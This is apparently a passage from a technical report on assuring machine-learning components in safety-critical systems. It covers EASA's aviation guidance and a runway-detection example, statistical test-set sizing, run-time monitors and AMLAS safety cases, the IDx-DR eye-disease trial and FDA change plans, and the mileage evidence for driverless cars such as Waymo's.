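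EASA, the European regulator, proposes "learning assurance", which requires developers to control and document the data, training and tests so that reviewers can check how the network was made even though they can't read it. The American FAA has similar concerns but puts more weight on measurements of the finished network.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then up from unit tests to tests of the whole system. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), adds a second V to make a W. The first V runs from requirements down through data and training, then up to tests of the trained network. The second runs down through installing the network on the aircraft's computer, then up to tests of the installed version.

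One of EASA's worked examples is a landing aid for small aircraft, developed by the company Daedalean. A camera on the nose photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path and shows the pilot the result.

The developers first define the operational design domain. For the landing aid, the main parameters are altitude, angle of descent, sideways position, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Each parameter needs a range. The network's domain can be narrower than the whole system's, for example by excluding some weather in which the aircraft may still fly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, criticizes the lack of further EASA guidance on how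 to define these domains.

The next step is to set requirements for the data, such as where the images come from and how accurately people must label them. In the example, annotators mark the runway's corners in every image, and reviewers check a sample of their work. The developers also record every change to an image, such as an adjustment to its contrast, so that someone else could repeat it. This record serves part of the purpose that traceability to code serves for ordinary software. If the network misjudges runways at dusk, engineers can look up which dusk images it learned from and who labelled them.

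The data must also be complete, meaning it must cover the whole domain. EASA describes one method of checking this, which is to divide each parameter's range into bands and count the images in every combination of bands. With five bands for each of the eight parameters, there are 5^8, or 390,625, combinations. Even a full count would miss much of what matters in an image, such as a road beside the runway that looks like a second runway. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background.

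Representative data, by contrast, contains conditions in the proportions found in operation, like tests drawn from an operational profile. The two aims can conflict, because a test set with enough hazy evening landings to be informative may contain far more of them than pilots meet. Testers then have to weight the results to correct for this.

Developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the network to the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and keep the test set for the end. ("Validation" here does not mean checking that a system serves the real need.) In Daedalean's project, a separate group created the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. The developers also split the images by runway and landing, because a network could otherwise score well by recognising runways it had already seen.

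During training, the developers record the settings and how the error falls. They also repeat the training on slightly different selections of images to check that the result does not depend on a few of them. The network must not keep learning in flight, because the aircraft would then carry a different network from the one the engineers tested.

### Testing the trained and the installed network

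Engineers now run the trained network on the test set for the first time and check its accuracy against the requirements. They then add small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and try difficult conditions, images from outside the domain, and adversarial examples. EASA considers formal verification promising but says it currently works only around individual inputs. In Daedalean's project, engineers also mapped which parts of an image most affected the network's output, which could reveal that it was relying on a nearby building instead of the runway. A sensitivity analysis then showed how an error in locating the runway's corners affects the aircraft's calculated position.

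If the results are poor, the developers may change the data or the training. This can spoil the test set, because they now know which images the network got wrong, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

Installing the network can change it too. Engineers convert it to another file format and may store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. They have to show that these changes do not harm its behaviour, repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer, and then test it with the real camera and the surrounding software. The hardware is an unsolved problem, because existing guidance doesn't cover graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict. Daedalean's flight tests used commercial graphics processors that were not certified.

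A last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", confirms that the earlier checks were complete. For example, the performance tests must cover all pairs of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and if each parameter has five bands, there are 700 combinations to cover. Testing that many is practical, but a network could pass these tests and still fail whenever low sun, haze and a steep approach occur together.

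The landing aid also shows how cautious EASA is. The system is assumed to be capable of contributing to a hazardous failure, which would normally make it Level B software. But EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled data only at Level C or below, and it does not let developers claim a lower level for a part inside the learned component. Daedalean's project also did not write out a full set of requirements, so it demonstrates the method but is not a complete approval.

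### How large must the test set be?

EASA asks for a generalisation guarantee, a limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than it did during development. The simplest kind comes from the test set. Suppose a network gets some fraction of n test images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this measured error rate is far from the true one:

P(measured and true rates differ by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

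If δ is the largest acceptable chance of being misled, setting the right-hand side to δ or less gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), n is 3.689 ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400 images.

| Margin on the error rate | Test images for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 |
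| 0.01 percentage points | 184 million |

Each tenfold improvement in precision takes a hundred times as many images, because ε is squared.

The formula does not include the size of the network, so the guarantee is equally strong for a network with ten weights or a billion. It is also conservative, because it must hold even for a network that is wrong half the time. If a network makes no mistakes on the test images, the rule for failure-free tests of reactor software requires only 299 images to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1%.

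However, the network must be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If developers try 100 finished networks on the same test set and keep the best, the guarantee has to hold for all 100 at once. Replacing δ with δ/100 in the formula raises the requirement to about 41,500 images. Even that correction is not enough if they use the results to decide how to retrain the network.

The images must also be independent. At 30 frames a second, a video camera records 18,445 images in about ten minutes, perhaps during a handful of landings. Successive frames are nearly identical, so they provide little evidence about other runways. If the network performs better on some runways than on others, the number of different runways matters more than the number of images.

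Finally, the guarantee concerns only the average error rate, so it can hold even if the network always fails in certain conditions. For example, if low sun affects 0.5% of landings and the network fails in all of them, its overall error rate could still be as low as 0.5%, which is under a 1% limit.

### Why learning theory gives such loose limits

A second kind of guarantee works from the training data, so it needs no separate test set. It has to allow for the fact that the developers chose the network because it fitted those data. The usual allowance depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. If d is the VC dimension and N is the number of training images, one version of the limit given by EASA is

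gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

The gap is the difference between the error rates in training and in service. Suppose both d and N are one million. At 95% confidence, the limit on the gap is 0.83, so a network with no errors in training might be wrong up to 83% of the time in service. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

The limit is loose because it covers every network that training could have produced, including ones that only memorise their training data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly with random labels, which could only be memorised. Networks trained on correct labels usually do much better on new images, but a formula that depends only on the type of network gives the same limit for both.

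EASA concludes that limits of this kind are often too large to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data. It says tighter limits may be possible, for example by first compressing the network into a simpler form. Meanwhile, developers can use limits based on the test set, if they can obtain a large enough one.

EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year study of such problems by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA (2024), the team examined data representativeness, generalisation and robustness, tried methods on aviation examples, and proposed a practical way to carry out the W-shaped process.

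MLEAP found that developers have to assess data completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement. One of the methods, principal component analysis, reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that engineers can plot the images as points and look for gaps. But a gap may be a combination that never occurs, such as bright sunlight at midnight, and only someone who knows the subject can tell that from a real omission. The study gave developers better tools for finding weak data, but it did not give reviewers a formula for declaring a dataset complete.

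### Where the rules stand

None of the main European documents was a binding rule by early December 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or works alongside them | Published March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques | Published June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
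| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

Proposed Issue 03 would extend the guidance to systems that operate with nobody present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules (EASA, 2026).

EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments on it. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

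EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which developers may eventually use for learned components as they use DO-178C for ordinary software. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to Level C. An early vote on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists a supplement on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

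### The American approach

The FAA started with individual products. It negotiates the evidence for each unusual design in a document called an issue paper, and plans to write general rules once it has more experience. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one of its early cases, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation. A wrong suggestion would do little harm because the pilot decides, so the software is only Level D.

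Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only a small part of a larger program. Cofer works for Collins, so the account is partly the company's own, but the case establishes that a learned component can pass the existing American process at a low level of risk.

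The FAA has also objected that ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the network they deliver. It wants developers to state and measure properties of the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

This objection is reasonable, because it is hard to say how much good process reduces the failure rate, as Rushby noted about DO-178C. But measurement has limits too. As the table of test images shows, a developer who needs an error rate below one in a million cannot realistically measure it with labelled photographs, and will have to rely partly on the quality of the data and the training. British nuclear regulators settled on asking for both kinds of evidence, and the two aviation authorities may eventually do the same.

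Manufacturers' immediate worry is cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work in the industry, warn that satisfying two different systems could make some learned components too expensive to certify.

### Run-time monitors

If testing cannot rule out rare errors, engineers can try to make them harmless. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine nears an unsafe state, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement for vehicles and aircraft with learned components.

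EASA's concept paper describes an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner around an airport. An invented version of that system illustrates how the guarantee works. In this version, a learned controller steers and sets the speed, while a safe controller only brakes, slowing the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. Up to one second can pass between a check by the monitor and the brakes taking hold.

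Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second towards a parked truck. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates by 1 metre per second over the next second, so the aircraft covers 10.5 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes another 11² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 30 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to braking while the truck is at least 41 metres away. If it always does, the aircraft will stop in time whatever the learned controller does, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

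The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The safe controller must be able to prevent an accident from every situation in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. If ice halves the braking, the aircraft needs 71 metres, and switching at 41 is too late.
- The engineers' assumptions about the surroundings must hold. A truck that drives towards the aircraft uses up some of the margin.
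- The monitor must know the distance to within a stated error. If it can be wrong by 5 metres, it has to switch at 46.
- The monitor, the switch and the brakes must keep working, and on time, when the learned controller fails.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for perception. If only a neural network can detect the truck, the monitor gets the truck's distance from the component it is supposed to check, so it also misses any truck the network misses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the rest of the system's model of its surroundings. They suggest that a perception component should report how uncertain it is, and output "unknown" when it cannot tell. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is reliable, and a network can report high confidence when it is wrong.

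Daedalean's landing aid uses partial checks. It estimates its own uncertainty and looks for images unlike its training data, and it switches off its guidance if either check fails. Engineers can also compare its output with satellite positioning or, at airports that have one, a radio landing system. A geometric check could reject a set of four corners that doesn't match any real runway, but a taxiway of about the right shape would pass.

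Switching off is safe in this case because the aid works only by day and in clear weather, when the pilot can see the runway and land without help, so the pilot is in effect the safe controller. An aircraft that had to land itself in fog would need another source of guidance good enough to land with, and that might make the network unnecessary.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS

Someone must still explain how all this evidence shows that the component is safe. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building that part of a safety case. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) summarise its six stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. The examples below are invented.

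| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Take the safety requirements for the component from the analysis of the whole system | Guidance must not lead the aircraft off the runway |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into requirements for the network | Place each corner within 4 pixels in 99% of images |
| 3. Data | Justify the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | Use the same camera model as the aircraft |
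| 4. Learning | Train the network, test it internally and log the decisions | Record why they chose this design |
| 5. Verification | Test against requirements, using data kept from the developers | Try 200 runways that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component in the complete system and log its errors | Fly approaches with the pilot in control |

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that connects a claim to its supporting evidence. For stage 5, the claim might be that the network meets its accuracy requirement throughout the domain. The developers fill in the template and attach the test results. If the results do not support the claim, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images.

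The method makes gaps easier to see. A reviewer who asks why 4 pixels is accurate enough should find the answer in stage 2. But AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements from the wider system are correct, and leaves the overall safety case to justify them. A mistake like Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions to MCAS would therefore go undetected in all six stages.

Imrie and colleagues, one of whom helped write the original AMLAS, have adapted it for reinforcement learning. Software trained this way often learns in a simulator and has no fixed set of labelled examples, so in stage 3 the developers justify the simulator and the plans for training and testing.

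The main criticism, which applies to safety cases in general, is that an argument can persuade people without being sound. Leveson warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. An earlier example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

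A template does not prevent this, and a neatly completed one may make it worse. Suppose a safety case for the landing aid states that the network got 0.4% of 20,000 test images wrong, and cites Hoeffding's inequality to conclude that its true error rate is below 1.4%. The arithmetic is right and every field in the template is filled in. But if the images came from video of six landings, the conclusion does not follow, and a reviewer will notice only by asking about their source.

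Leveson's remedy was to have people try to show that the system is unsafe. For the landing aid, an independent team could assume that the network will miss a runway, then search for the combination of weather, lighting and airport that would cause it to.

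## An eye-disease detector tested against criteria fixed in advance

Europe's aviation rules for learned components are still mostly drafts, but medical regulators have been authorising such components for years. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading them. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. Much of the evidence came from one trial, in which researchers tested a frozen version of the software on 900 people and judged it against criteria they had set beforehand.

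Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the blindness it causes, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The company IDx therefore designed its software for ordinary doctors' offices.

### Keeping the maker out of its own trial

An operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks whether they are good enough to use. Neural networks then look for particular signs of disease, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and another learned algorithm combines their findings into one result for the patient, which indicates whether the disease is more than mild. If it is, the patient should see a specialist.

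*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how IDx gave up control of this software before the trial began. A contractor, CCR, locked the software, did any maintenance, and held the images and results, which IDx could not see until the data were final. Another contractor, Emmes, managed the data and audited the sites.

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled the 900 participants, all adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the software with the kind of people who would use it.

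To establish the test oracle, which medical researchers call the reference standard, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and a scan showing the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's answers. These photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, so the readers could find disease that the software missed because its own images did not show it.

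The trial resembles a witnessed factory test in some ways, but different people controlled the evidence.

| | Factory test at Hinkley Point C | IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Software version, test steps, expected results | Software version, examination procedure, analysis plan, success criteria |
| Who ran the test | The supplier | Staff at ten medical practices |
| Who held the records | The supplier | Outside contractors |
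| Who gave the right answers | The writers of the test procedure | Readers in Wisconsin |
| Who judged the result | The supplier and licensee, with the regulator sampling | The trial's statisticians, then FDA |
| Effect of a wrong answer | A ticket and an investigation | One more error in the total |

Nobody from FDA had to watch the examinations, because the contractors did much of a witness's job by controlling which version of the software ran and making it hard for IDx to drop an unfavorable result. But IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. The Common Criteria has the same weakness, because vendors pay the laboratories that test their products.

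The last row of the table shows the largest difference. IDx-DR missed 25 people with the disease and raised 65 false alarms, and still passed. Engineers at Hinkley Point C would have had to explain each of those 90 errors.

### What 819 patients can show

The software and the reading centre both produced a result for 819 participants. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

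| | Correct answers | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Level to rule out | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw percentages because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for a change partway through the trial, when the sites began looking for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the disease.

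The last two columns need care because the sources describe the thresholds differently. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same figures. According to the statistical methods, however, the trial succeeded if it could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the performance the designers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

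This matters for sensitivity but not for specificity, whose whole confidence interval lies above both levels. The sensitivity estimate is above 85%, but its interval starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could well be 83%. In a standard binomial test, 161 correct answers out of 198, or 81%, would have been enough to rule out 75%. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity exceeds 85%, the researchers would have needed about 750 people with the disease, assuming the software still detected 87.4% of them.

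The trial provides much weaker evidence about rare forms of the disease. The software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form, but by the formula for failure-free tests, 16 successes rule out only miss rates above 17%, at 95% confidence.

Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were not good enough, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses lowers sensitivity to 83%, but this is harsh, since clinics following the label would retest or refer anyone without a result.

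How often a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, about 48% of the same software's positive results would be correct.

### The same system in a German hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tried the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital between February 2020 and November 2021. Only 63.4% of them got a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial. Staff could not obtain photographs of 92 patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228.

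The main reason is probably the procedure. The American operators could retake the photographs several times and then use drops to widen the pupils, which nearly a quarter of their patients needed. Hunfeld and colleagues allowed neither, to imitate a busy clinic. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, very close to the German figure. The match may be partly luck, since the patients differed and some of the German photographs came from another make of camera. Even so, the American trial's high figure seems to depend on the retakes and eye drops as well as the software.

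Practice also affected how many photographs the software rejected. It rejected 47% of one medical student's photographs on the first day, none on the fourth, and 19% after a six-month break.

Among patients who got a result, the software agreed with a specialist's examination in 54.2%, overestimated the disease in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. Overestimates are the safer error, but they send people to specialists unnecessarily. This version gave four grades, so exact agreement was harder than in the American trial, and each patient had only one specialist's examination as the reference. For severe disease, sensitivity was 94.4%.

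### When the software changes

The 2018 result applies only to the version that CCR locked, since retraining can alter the software's answer for any patient.

The makers of IDx-DR have updated it at least twice. Innolitics records that the FDA cleared a version in June 2021 based on software checks and a usability study, with no new clinical data. For version 2.3, in June 2022, the company reran the software on images from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as before.

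Reusing the images is cheap and allows a direct comparison on the same patients. But the trial had ended years earlier, so its results were no longer hidden from the company. That may have made the images unsuitable as a test set, a problem EASA warns about for aircraft.

FDA now offers manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA issued the current version in August 2025 and kept the three parts. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach.

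Suppose a company finds that its eye-disease detector rejects too many photographs of people with cataracts, which cloud the lens. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the networks with more photographs of eyes with cataracts. Keep the same camera, patient group and possible answers |
| Protocol: data | Collect 20,000 training images from 30 clinics. Have a contractor hold test images from eight other clinics |
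| Protocol: retraining | Change only the weights, and freeze them before the test |
| Protocol: evaluation | Reach lower 95% confidence limits of 82% for sensitivity and 86% for specificity, and reject fewer photographs than the old version |
| Protocol: update | Release to five clinics for a month, then to all. Tell users, and keep the old version ready |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: more people get a result. Risk: the software accepts cloudy photographs and misses disease in them |

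Suppose the test includes 400 people with retinopathy and the new version detects 352 of them. Its sensitivity is 88%, with a confidence interval of about 84% to 91%, which meets the sensitivity criterion. If it meets the other criteria too, the company can release it without asking FDA. In factory-test terms, FDA has released the hold point in advance, on conditions. A version that fails cannot be released, and a change outside the plan, such as adding a new camera, may need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a new application is needed.

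The plan in this example could still be too weak to reveal that a new version does worse for some patients. If the old version detected 350 of the same 400 people, the new one looks slightly better. But it may have detected 22 people the old version missed and missed 20 the old version detected, and those 20 may all have cataracts. A separate criterion for cataract patients would help only if the test included enough of them. If it included 40 and the new version detected 35, the confidence interval for the detection rate would still be wide, from roughly 74% to 95%.

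The plan should also compare each new version with the original. If each update is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 87% to 77% without breaking a rule.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 of 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public records for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for telling users. The researchers could not explain the low uptake.

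### The European Union's testing duty

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to test a high-risk AI system before it goes on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. Medical AI is generally high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This would include IDx-DR, which Hunfeld and colleagues describe as a Class IIa device in Europe.

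The Act does not specify the thresholds, or whether only the estimate or the whole confidence interval must exceed them. With a threshold of 85%, IDx-DR's sensitivity would pass if only the estimate had to exceed it, but fail if the whole interval did. Technical standards could settle this, but they are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the duty.

It was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Commission proposed in 2025, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cooley sets out. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

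Manufacturers will therefore need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. The Act has a partial counterpart to FDA's plans. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as one.

The duty may change again for medical devices. The 2026 amendments let the Commission limit requirements that duplicate those in medical device law, if that law is equally protective. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

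### How good is the evidence for other devices?

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency warns is incomplete, had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Most of these devices did not follow IDx-DR's route. Of the 903 on the list in August 2024, 877 came through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (RAPS, 2025). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this process does not require a manufacturer to enrol patients and test the device on them.

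In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the same 903 devices. Public documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices, reported no study for 218, and lacked this information for 180. Manufacturers later recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those with no study and 7.2% of those with missing information.

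These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only 43 recalls in all. When Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7% for a typical device with a study and 4.9% for one without. The uncertainty around each estimate is much larger than the gap between them. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because software that misses disease may never be recalled if no one notices the errors.

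IDx-DR's own results are a better argument against relying on stored images. An almost identical version missed about 3% of patients with the disease in a laboratory dataset (97% sensitivity), whereas IDx-DR missed about 13% in the trial (87% sensitivity). Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity partly to the reference standard. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same images that the software analysed, so they could not catch disease that those images did not show. The trial's novice photographers and less selective enrolment probably also contributed.

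*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that regulators should consider whether devices improve patients' health as well as whether they are accurate, and that gaps in evidence pass from one 510(k) device to the next. The IDx-DR trial did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight. This gap is smaller for retinopathy than for many diseases because early treatment is known to work, but the benefit still depends on patients keeping their appointments with a specialist. Stored images may be enough to test software that measures a blood vessel for a radiologist viewing the same scan, but they are much weaker evidence for software that makes the diagnosis alone.

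## Automated driving: road miles, witnessed track tests and simulated scenarios

The IDx-DR trial could measure the software's accuracy with 819 patients because nearly a quarter of them had the disease. Fatal crashes are far rarer. American drivers cover about 90 million miles per death, so a road trial of ordinary length shows little about how often a driverless car will kill someone. Developers therefore add track tests, simulation and a safety case to their road miles, and experts disagree about which of these should count most.

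### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, treated each mile as a test that the car passes or fails, and applied the failure-free test rule that nuclear assessors use. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer needs

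n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
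| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test without failures is the best case for the developer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Small improvements are even harder to detect. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

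Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, and drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's fleet of 55 cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles.

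### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in similar conditions.

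The distance is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With one death, the same rule requires about 435 million miles. The death counts even if Waymo's software was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's mistake.

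The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In the same report, Waymo's rate in Phoenix is 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.98 for the benchmark human driver. Over the 68.6 million miles Waymo had driven there by the end of 2025, that is about 40 crashes, compared with 136 expected at the benchmark rate. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between 60% and 79%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the Phoenix figures imply about one instead of seven. Because these counts are so small, the true reduction could be anything from about 20% to nearly 100%.

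The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

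The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. A count of crashes is almost useless without mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes California had recorded by 19 November. That high share may only mean that Waymo does most of the state's driverless driving.

Crashes involving Waymo's cars have probably injured far fewer people than crashes involving human drivers would have on the same streets. It is less clear how far that result applies to other cars, roads and drivers.

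The software keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. This matters less for injuries than for deaths. At the Phoenix benchmark rate, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes in five million miles, while a car that was 80% safer would have about two. A car no safer than a person would have two or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. If Waymo's rides average five miles, its fleet drives five million miles in two weeks, so each new version can soon have its own injury record. For deaths, the same fleet would need just over two years to drive 275 million miles, and few versions are likely to last that long.

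Waymo also chooses where it drives. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study included no highway driving. A record from slow city streets is weak evidence about freeways, though conservative Bayesian inference is one way to count it at a reduced weight.

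The average human driver is a low standard too, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that put alcohol in 41% of fatal crashes. If sobriety prevented all of those crashes, the human death rate would fall to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the failure-free distance would rise to about 466 million miles. Sobriety would not prevent all of them, so the distance for a sober driver lies between that figure and the one for the average driver.

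### Track tests with a technical service

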